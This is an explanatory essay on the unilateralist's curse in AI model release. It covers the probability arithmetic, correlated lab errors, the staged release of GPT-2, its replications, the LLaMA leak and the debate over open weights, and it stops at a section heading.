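# The unilateralist's curse in AI: model release, open weights and decisions by a single lab

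## What is the unilateralist's curse, and when does it arise?

The unilateralist's curse is a bias that arises when any one member of a group can act for everybody. Such groups do harmful things too often, even when every member means well. Suppose five AI companies have each trained a similar model and are deciding whether to publish it for anyone to download. All five want what is best for the world. Four conclude that publication would do more harm than good and hold the model back. The fifth reads the evidence more favourably and publishes, so the model becomes as public as it would be if all five had favoured release.

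*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem under this name. It opens with the examples of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish, a sports team planning a surprise party, and twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates. AI companies fit the pattern because several of them often have similar models. In OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

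A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever has them can run and alter the model. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. With hosted access, people use the model through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and cut them off. In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or more restricted versions first and waits between steps to see what happens. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places these options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with OpenAI's language model GPT-2 as the example of staging. The important difference for the curse is that a developer can withdraw hosted access, but nobody can recall published weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses.

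### The arithmetic

Bostrom and colleagues model the situation with N agents and an initiative whose true value, V*, is positive if the initiative would serve the common good and negative if it would damage it. Each agent sees only V* plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors, and acts if this estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

If V* is negative, an agent rightly holds back as long as its error is no larger than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). For nothing to happen, all N agents must hold back, and because their errors are independent the probabilities multiply. The chance that somebody wrongly acts is therefore

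P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one), a single agent goes wrong only when its error exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 49.9% (the paper puts it above 50%, but the formula gives slightly less). The chance rises to 57.8% with five agents and 96.8% with twenty, even though no agent in the larger groups is more reckless or worse informed than the single agent.

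Whether the initiative goes ahead depends on the highest estimate of its value, which tends to rise as the group grows. With standard normal errors, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. The average of many independent estimates, by contrast, tends to settle near the truth. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why majorities can judge well, and Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as, in a sense, the obverse of that theorem.

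The same mechanism makes large groups unlikely to miss a beneficial initiative. If V* = +1, a lone agent wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, while five agents all hold back about once in ten thousand cases. Adding independent actors therefore makes outcomes worse when an initiative is harmful and better when it is beneficial, and the balance depends on how often each kind comes up and how much is at stake.

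The risk also depends on how bad the initiative is compared with the spread of opinion about it. At V* = −3, the chance that at least one of twenty agents goes ahead is only 2.7%, because that agent would have to overestimate the initiative's value by three standard deviations. The curse is therefore strongest for moderately bad ideas about which informed people disagree, and much weaker for ideas that nearly everyone can see are terrible. Model releases look more like the ideas people disagree about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that a decision to hold weights back requires more confidence in the evaluations than existing methods can provide. In the model of the curse, this means that agents' errors are large.

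### Labs that make the same mistake

The rise from 15.9% to 96.8% depends on the labs' errors being independent. Suppose all twenty labs rely on the same flawed test and so make the same error. Then either all of them wrongly favor release or none does, and the chance of a wrongful release is 15.9%, the same as for one lab. The relevant N is the number of independent judgments, which may be far smaller than the number of companies.

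Li and Hai (2026) prove a general version of this in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They study committees that accept a proposal once a fixed number of members approve. A unilateralist situation is one where a single approval is enough, so any member can act whatever the others think. As the correlation between members' errors approaches one, a committee with any threshold comes to behave like a single member.

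Between the extremes, N still has an effect, but a weaker one. The figures below use V* = −1 and normally distributed errors, and vary only the correlation between the errors.

| Labs able to publish | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.6 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 34.6% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 38.0% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 58.3% | 15.9% |

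At a correlation of 0.6, twenty labs are about as dangerous as five independent ones. That value is only an illustration, but it has some basis. Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject items in four benchmarks, and found average correlations of 0.58 to 0.60 between open-weight models from different families. Those models were checking facts and code, so it would be a stretch to apply the number to executives weighing a release. Still, labs read the same papers and often run similar tests, so some correlation seems likely.

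Shared error does not in itself protect against bad decisions. When twenty labs all make the same mistake, consulting one another would not expose it. Having many labs also no longer helps good initiatives go ahead. At V* = +1, labs with identical errors all wrongly hold back 15.9% of the time, as often as a single lab would.

### The conditions, and the things that resemble the curse

The model requires four conditions to hold together. The agents must share an aim, so that they disagree only about what would serve the common good. Their errors must be at least partly independent. Each must be able to act without the others' consent, and one act must be enough to bring about the result for everybody.

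Open weights meet the last two conditions well. The decision to release them rests solely on the developer's judgment, with no shared standards to guide it, according to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an analysis from a European think tank. One upload then serves everyone who wants a copy. Irreversibility is not strictly required, since Bostrom and colleagues hold that the curse also arises, in a milder form, for acts that somebody can undo. It does raise the price of each mistake. (The arithmetic also runs in reverse where any one member can block something that needs everybody's agreement.)

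The shared aim is harder to establish, and several familiar problems resemble the curse but lack that aim. The most similar is the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that each bidder has a private, partial estimate of an item's worth and the most over-optimistic bidder wins, so the winner tends to overpay. The statistics are identical, but the bidder is trying to do well for itself and bears the loss, whereas the unilateralist is trying to do good and the loss falls on everybody.

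A race for advantage differs from the unilateralist's curse. In a race, a company may publish a model it considers harmful on balance because it expects a rival to publish first and take the users. Better information would not stop it, since it has not misjudged the harm. Pooling estimates would help a group under the curse but not a group in a race, where each member needs some assurance that the others will also hold back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* likewise treats competitive and geopolitical pressure as an obstacle to restraint separate from uncertainty about a model's risks.

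A company that knows its release will hurt other people, but goes ahead because it will profit, is not an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, separates two ways in which a self-interested agent can harm the common good. Its interests may conflict with everyone else's, or it may overestimate what it stands to gain. Only the overestimate is relevant to the curse. The paper also sets aside general optimism bias. If developers in general overrate their own products, even a developer with no peers is likely to release something harmful, so the number of other labs is not the cause.

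Real decisions mix these motives, which makes the curse hard to identify in any one case. An actor who goes ahead when others hold back is also not necessarily wrong. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure. Bostrom and colleagues use this as an example of unilateral action but decline to say whether it was a mistake. The curse concerns how often groups go wrong over many such decisions, so a single release is consistent with it but proves little.

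Armstrong accepts the theory but argues that institutions often catch optimists' errors before they do damage. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to weed out dangerous drugs. The curse matters most where no such filter exists, and Armstrong names three features of these fields: small risks of extreme harm, poor regulation and new technology. Because data on very rare disasters is scarce, different actors rely on theory to estimate the risk and reach very different answers, and this wider spread of errors makes the curse worse. Armstrong's example of a field with all three features was future AI, explicitly not the AI of 2016. Drugs go through their filters before they reach the public, but if a developer skips a check before publishing a model's weights, it is too late to do that check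 afterwards.

### What a rational lab would do

The analysis so far assumes that each agent acts only on its own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a fully rational agent would also consider what the other agents' decisions imply, as a good bidder does in an auction. A good bidder offers less than its own estimate because it will win only if everyone else valued the item lower, which would suggest that its estimate was too high. A lab can reason in the same way. If another lab is going to publish anyway, the first lab's choice changes nothing. Its choice matters only if all the others hold back, so it should estimate what the release would be worth given that every other lab looked at its own evidence and decided against it.

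Agents can counter the curse by requiring a higher estimate before they act. The paper calculates this threshold for a case in which V* is drawn from a standard normal distribution and each agent's error has the same spread. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but two agents should each require an estimate of 0.54, and four should each require about 1. When V* = −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four agents wrongly acts from 49.9% to 8.8%. When V* = +1, however, the four agents miss a good initiative 6.3% of the time, whereas they would almost never miss it if each acted on any estimate above zero.

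On balance, agents do better with a higher bar for acting. In *Unilateralist*, a message to a mailing list, Sandberg (2012) measured the loss against agents who could see the true value, and reported that one agent deciding alone loses roughly half as much as five naive agents. If all five use the higher bar, the loss halves again. They need not communicate, but each must have some idea of how many others there are, how noisy their evidence is and whether they follow the same rule. Raising the bar is one way to follow what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, the proposal that agents in this situation become less ready to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation. Where neither calculation nor discussion will work, they suggest moral norms, such as leaving the decision to the group as a whole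 or to one of its members.

The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that informal discussions apply the curse to well-meaning groups in general, when it holds only for agents who fail to consider what the others' silence implies. In the post's simplified setting, a paper is equally likely to be good or bad to publish, and each agent privately receives a signal that is right with a fixed probability, say 75%. Suppose four agents follow the rule "publish if your signal is favourable", and one of them receives a favourable signal. Its choice matters only if the other three stay silent, which under the rule means that their signals were unfavourable. One favourable signal against three unfavourable ones leaves a 10% chance that publication is good. The agent should therefore stay silent, so it has reason to break the rule if it expects the others to follow it.

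A rule of never publishing can fail as well. If nobody ever publishes, the others' silence gives an agent no information, so an agent with a favourable signal still sees a 75% chance that publication is good and should publish. In the stable outcome, agents with a favourable signal publish at random, with a probability that makes each of them indifferent between publishing and waiting. With 15 agents and 75% accurate signals, where publication is worthwhile if it is more likely good than bad, that probability is about 15%. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, had shown more generally that the best strategy identical agents can share without communicating is also an equilibrium, so none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone.

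The post takes its mathematics from work on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with private doubts may take that as evidence of guilt and vote to convict too. The paper shows that unanimity can then produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury. In the publication case, information stays unpublished only if every agent stays silent, and each agent reasons as the jurors do.

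Fifteen naive agents would publish a bad paper 98.7% of the time. With rational agents, the chance levels off at about 42% as the group grows, and they miss a good paper about 19% of the time. Having enough altruists with the power to act therefore does not inevitably lead to disaster. But the large rational group is still wrong about 31% of the time on average, while one agent following its own signal would be wrong 25% of the time, whether the paper was good or bad. According to the post, a majority vote would do far better. Sandberg's five agents did beat the lone agent, probably because they had graded estimates, which let a group leave the act to someone with an exceptionally strong case. Agents with only a yes-or-no signal cannot tell when a case is that strong.

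The post cites some encouraging evidence on whether real organisations reason this way. In laboratory juries, individuals partly follow the strategic logic, though the theory predicts the group's verdicts less well. Firms bidding in American federal auctions correct for the winner's curse impressively well. But auctions are a favourable test, because a firm that overpays loses its own money, finds out, and bids again. A lab that publishes a harmful model may never learn how much of the later damage came from its decision, and most of the harm falls on other people, so the lab has less opportunity and less reason to learn the habit.

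## What happened when GPT-2 and LLaMA were held back?

In February 2019 OpenAI had a language model, GPT-2, that could continue almost any prompt with coherent paragraphs. It thought the model might do harm if released, and it knew that others could build something similar. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the lab: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. AI researchers at the time usually shared their trained models. OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters (weights), but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the dataset and the training code.

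OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 describes a unilateralist situation, though not by that name. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the skill to reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It hoped that holding the model back would initially limit how many organisations could do this, and would give the field time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was the right one.

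### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million version in August and the full model in November. Before the May release, it considered how soon others would replicate the model and judged that many could already train one that size. It also gave outside partners early access to the larger versions. Research teams at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies and the universities of Oregon and Texas studied how people responded to the model's text, how extremists might use it, what biases it had and how well software could detect it.

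OpenAI reported in August that, in a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. In another survey, which rated credibility out of ten, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI counted the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model.

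Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury team fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and the models produced propaganda for all four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the lab had estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

OpenAI found very little actual misuse of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the lab monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The lab found no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. However, it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing in private.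 This is a serious gap, because the report considers such well-resourced groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse.

### The other people who could publish

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. It was difficult partly because people had to talk candidly about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation.

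Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example. In May they presented Grover, a model in the style of GPT-2 that could write fake news and help detect it. They held back the larger versions at first, worked through how people might abuse them, and discussed their findings with OpenAI and others.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to releasing a copy of the full GPT-2 model alone. Leahy wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that the copy took about 200 hours of work and cost €600 to €800, and that it was trained on computers Google provided through a research programme. Leahy planned to release it on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to, and asked for arguments. On 13 June Leahy announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that the model would stay private, and thanked the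 people who had responded to the plan. Solaiman and colleagues also attribute the change of mind to discussions with researchers.

By then Leahy also knew the copy was poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports measurements made with OpenAI's help. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47, where lower is better. Leahy doubted that the copy was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2 already public. But Leahy thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, and that releasing it would undermine the case for caution Leahy now wanted to make. In reply to a reader, Leahy called the decision to withhold it mostly symbolic, a signal of good-faith cooperation, and said the copy's weakness had if anything been an argument for releasing it.

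Leahy came close to following the principle of conformity by announcing the plan, leaving several weeks for objections and yielding to them. The episode also shows how wrong one person's judgement can be, since Leahy had wrongly assumed that similar hardware and code would produce a similar model. But one person's restraint achieves little if others remain free to act.

In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied for master's degrees at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that it wasn't. Two students with no experience of language modelling had replicated it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so many other people could too. They also argue that large language models were the best available means of detecting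 machine-written text, so publishing one was a step towards defending against its misuse. They had adapted much of their code from Grover, so a cautious team's work made a less cautious release easier. Leahy had OpenAI's help in evaluating a copy, but Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed.

This case partly fits the curse. Everybody involved gave reasons that concerned the public good, although Solaiman and colleagues note that the Brown group published partly to show that it could be done. A single upload made a full-size model public about two months before OpenAI released its own. The replicators could act without OpenAI's consent, but they were not wholly independent, since both projects ran on computing power from the same Google programme. Google could in principle have made its support conditional on restraint, though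 Leahy describes a programme that asked for no formal qualifications or rigorous application.

The Brown release does not appear to have caused the harm that the curse predicts. OpenAI's monitoring found no strong evidence of misuse in the months that followed, and OpenAI then published the same kind of model itself. On this evidence, Gokaslan and Cohen's decision to publish was early but not wrong. Their reasoning would have been risky with a more dangerous model, however. They inferred that publishing would change little because other people could do it too, but that follows only if someone else is going to publish, and nobody yet had. A rational agent in the model of the curse would have treated the other groups' silence as some evidence against publication. It was weak evidence here, because some of those groups may have kept quiet for commercial reasons or out of respect for OpenAI's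 process. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown project as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

### Did the delay do any good?

In the first two days of discussion, academic specialists in language processing reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the lab and questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

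Cohen made a more specific objection. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's own results partly support this, since its detectors became more accurate and robust when it trained them on the output of larger models. But researchers didn't need the weights to train detectors this way, because in May OpenAI had published sample texts from all four model sizes, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. The objection is stronger for work like Middlebury's, which required changing the model itself, since until August only OpenAI's partners could do that with the larger versions.

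Defenders of the delay put more weight on its value as practice than on GPT-2's dangers. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had done little in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded OpenAI's intention but questioned the fanfare.

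A norm showed some sign of taking hold. The AI company Hugging Face held back some of its own models, and Salesforce drew on a process from the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body, when it decided to publish a language model called CTRL. By November other developers had released models larger than GPT-2, so the delay offered hardly any protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

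Five years later, Clark had become more sceptical. Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that the misuses OpenAI had predicted did arrive, but mostly with far better systems and later than the lab had expected. Clark also suspected that the slow release had prompted more replications than an ordinary one would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. This complicates the theory, because the model of the curse treats the number of actors and their readiness to act as fixed, whereas a lab that publicly withholds something may increase both. The suspicion remains unproven, and Clark's examples include Grover, whose developers were being cautious themselves.

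Falling training costs had a similar effect. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, after doubling the available estimates for both years to be safe. Each year more people can afford to train a model of this kind, so a lab that withholds one gains some time but cannot keep such models scarce.

### LLaMA

Meta restricted who could have its LLaMA models in 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) presents four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta would decide case by case. Approved applicants could download the weights rather than only use the models through a hosted service, but the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta said it was sharing the models because few researchers could study large models closely,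 which held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation.

According to Clark, in *Import AI 320* and the issue before it, LLaMA's weights seemed to be going to anyone with an American university email address. Clark bet readers $100 that the weights would turn up on a file-sharing network within six months, and they did in about a week. Somebody posted them on the forum 4chan on 3 March as a torrent, a file that people download from one another's computers, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Al-Sibai, writing for the website Futurism, thought the most likely source was a person with approved access.

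Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). The company asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds, though a takedown request can't remove the copies on people's own machines. Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*).

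Within weeks, enthusiasts had the two smaller models running on a laptop, and one of them got the smallest running on a Raspberry Pi, a miniature hobbyist computer, where it took ten seconds to produce each word or word fragment. Stanford researchers built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and took it down soon afterwards, partly because it gave incorrect answers. Another derivative, Vicuna, became the language component of LLaVA, a model that could also interpret images. Willison (2023) was trying out LLaVA by 19 April. The leak was not necessarily responsible for all of this, since Meta had meant to supply LLaMA to researchers like those at Stanford.

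On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own systems. The senators acknowledged that open models help research and competition. They gave little evidence of harm from LLaMA. People had used it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and it would write a message impersonating somebody's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators conceded that the full scope of abuse was not yet known. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science,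 according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, which also quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

### What a leak changes

Replicating GPT-2 for release took skill, weeks of work and a great deal of computing power, whereas anyone with a copy of LLaMA's files could publish them. Once a developer hands out weights, the chance that someone will release them depends on how many people hold a copy rather than how many labs could train such a model.

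Suppose a company sends its weights to 1,000 researchers, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of a leak is about 63%. With 100 recipients it would be just under 10%, and with 5,000 it would be above 99%. Keeping the risk below 5% with 1,000 recipients would require each one's chance of leaking to be no more than about one in 19,500. These numbers are invented, but they show why careful vetting can fail even when nearly every recipient is trustworthy.

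The calculation has the same form as the one for the curse, but here the probability covers carelessness, theft, mischief and spite as well as honest misjudgement. Better information about the model's risks would reduce only the misjudgement. Solaiman adds that researchers tend to share within their own circles, where a developer cannot see whether they pass weights on, though an approval process is still some barrier. Even when a developer offers hosted access, the weights can leak by another route. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, opened a hosted version ahead of a planned release.

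After a leak, the group grows again to include everyone who downloads the files. Each of them can alter the model or build a spam tool from it, whatever the others do, and they have no common purpose. The uploader may not have shared Meta's aims either. If an approved researcher leaked LLaMA because they sincerely believed open access would benefit the world, the leak was unilateral action in Bostrom and colleagues' sense, but not if the motive was amusement. Vice reported only that a member of 4chan had uploaded the file.

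Meta's own decision, a week earlier, resembles the curse more closely. Google and DeepMind had models of similar ability, PaLM and Chinchilla, and kept the weights to themselves, while Meta chose to distribute its own. But the companies' disagreement was probably not only about the common good. Clark saw a "race to the bottom" in which Meta was using open access to distinguish itself from its competitors, and the senators pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. If commercial advantage was the main reason, rivalry explains the release better than an honest overestimate of its benefits. Meta released later Llama models openly, so it evidently did not regard the spread of the first as a disaster.

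OpenAI's announcements, Gokaslan and Cohen's post, Meta's announcement and the senators' letter do not mention the unilateralist's curse. No prominent participant in the GPT-2 debate seems to have used the term at the time, so applying it to these cases is a later interpretation. A forum post, *[Linkpost & Discussion] AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, did suggest a smaller release as a case study in the curse. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, had trained a model on 3.3 million discussion threads from 4chan's politics board and let it post there.

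## Does publishing weights let one developer decide for everyone?

The argument that it does has four premises.

1. Several developers can each publish a model of similar ability.
2. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards.
3. The effects fall on everyone, including people who had no say in the decision.
4. Developers differ in their estimates of whether publication would do more good than harm.

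If all four are true, the developer with the most favourable estimate decides for the rest. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes much the same situation, in which one company can freely publish, after hardly any evaluation, a model that another thinks is too dangerous to open.

### How far the premises hold

Many developers publish weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists major open-weight releases from eight companies, five of them Chinese, between February 2023 and August 2026. One of the five, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored higher than recent ones from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta, and even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

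The best models are still closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind them and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap in cybersecurity and names GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as the leading open model there. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies least to the newest models, because only a few companies have a capability when it first appears, and the leading ones keep their best weights private. Others catch up within months, and the leaders' restraint then achieves little unless every newcomer also keeps its weights private.

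Hardly anyone disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that nobody can make users install a corrected version either, and that people who want to exploit a flaw have good reason to refuse it. Withholding is easier to reverse, because a developer that wrongly holds a model back for six months loses six months of benefits but can then publish it.

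But not everyone who can download a model's weights can run it. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected AI chips to run Kimi K3, the model from which it developed K3.1 Pro. A small hospital or a lone criminal is unlikely to own such a machine, though either might pay a company that hosts the model. These companies can sometimes monitor use, so publication does not end all oversight.

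The effects do reach people everywhere, but they include benefits. The remaining premise, that developers' estimates differ, is harder to check. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to CFG. They may have judged the risk differently from more cautious labs, or they may not have estimated it carefully. Moonshot did address one risk by cutting hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, and it says this reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

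### Why AI models differ from software flaws

Whether a release is harmful depends partly on whether it helps attackers more than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this. How much attackers gain depends largely on whether they would have got the same knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from one another, which the paper calls counterfactual possession. It also depends on whether they can understand and apply the knowledge. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. Weights, for example, are especially useful to someone who can run a model but cannot afford to train one.

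The same factors apply to defenders, whose gain also depends on how many people the publication prompts to look for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to distribute. These factors explain why computer security researchers usually publish the software flaws they find. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

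AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in the debate over GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped publish the Brown University copy, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, far less than OpenAI did. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is misleading because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to change than software. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful and hard to give up. A detector could help, but using it on phone calls might mean monitoring ordinary conversations. Attackers can also adapt. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

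Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their conclusion does not account for other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress. The contrast with software has narrowed since 2020, because hacking is now one of the main worries about open models, and programmers can patch the flaws that hackers exploit. But patches must be tested and installed before they protect anyone, and Commey notes that generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every patch.

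### "Someone else will publish it"

A developer may reason that its own release will change little because a rival will soon release something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument, although they do consider other ways that attackers could get the same knowledge without publication. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed how much risk open models add. It is reasonable to demand evidence of marginal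 risk from anyone who wants to restrict a model, since withholding the model prevents little if a web search gives the same help. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat weak evidence of risk as proof of safety, and they expect the risk to change as models and defences develop.

Every developer can pass this test while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. After twenty releases that each add 5%, the risk would be 2.65 times as high as at the start. These numbers are invented, but developers do compare their models with a changing baseline, so each advance in closed models makes room for a more capable open one. CFG calls OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss a moving target. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable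 than closed models, including GPT-5, which the company released two days later.

The total risk can rise faster if developers also count the releases they expect from rivals. Each of five labs with equally capable models might assume that another will publish, and so estimate that its own release adds almost no risk. If all five publish, the public bears the whole risk, but none of their assessments includes it. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a chosen year, would show the total.

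A lab that asks about the whole field can no longer justify publishing by saying that someone else will, but this does not remove the curse. Five labs that sincerely ask the question will still reach five different answers, and the most optimistic lab will publish. If rivals publish regardless, a lab that follows the rule may also lose users and revenue while preventing little harm. The marginal-risk test is the better guide to what one release changes, but it does not show whether the practice all developers are following is safe.

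### The case for keeping some models closed

Seger and colleagues, a group led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept that openness has so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. They argue that for some highly capable models the risks may soon outweigh the benefits, because the models could help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They expect openness to favour attackers more as models improve. Anyone with the weights can disable the safeguards or train the model in new dangerous skills, while developers find flaws slow to fix and cannot ensure that users adopt the fixes. The paper makes five recommendations:

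1. Developers and governments should recognise that some models will be too risky to open, at least at first.
2. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before opening a model, including what other people could train it to do.
3. Developers should consider alternatives, such as staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and democratic oversight.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on standards for releasing each component of a model.
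5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

Together these would shift influence over the decision to open a model away from private labs. That would also address the curse, though the paper's summary and introduction do not use the term. Its argument does not depend on the curse, because a company could make an irreversible mistake even if no other company could build such a model.

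### The dispute in 2026

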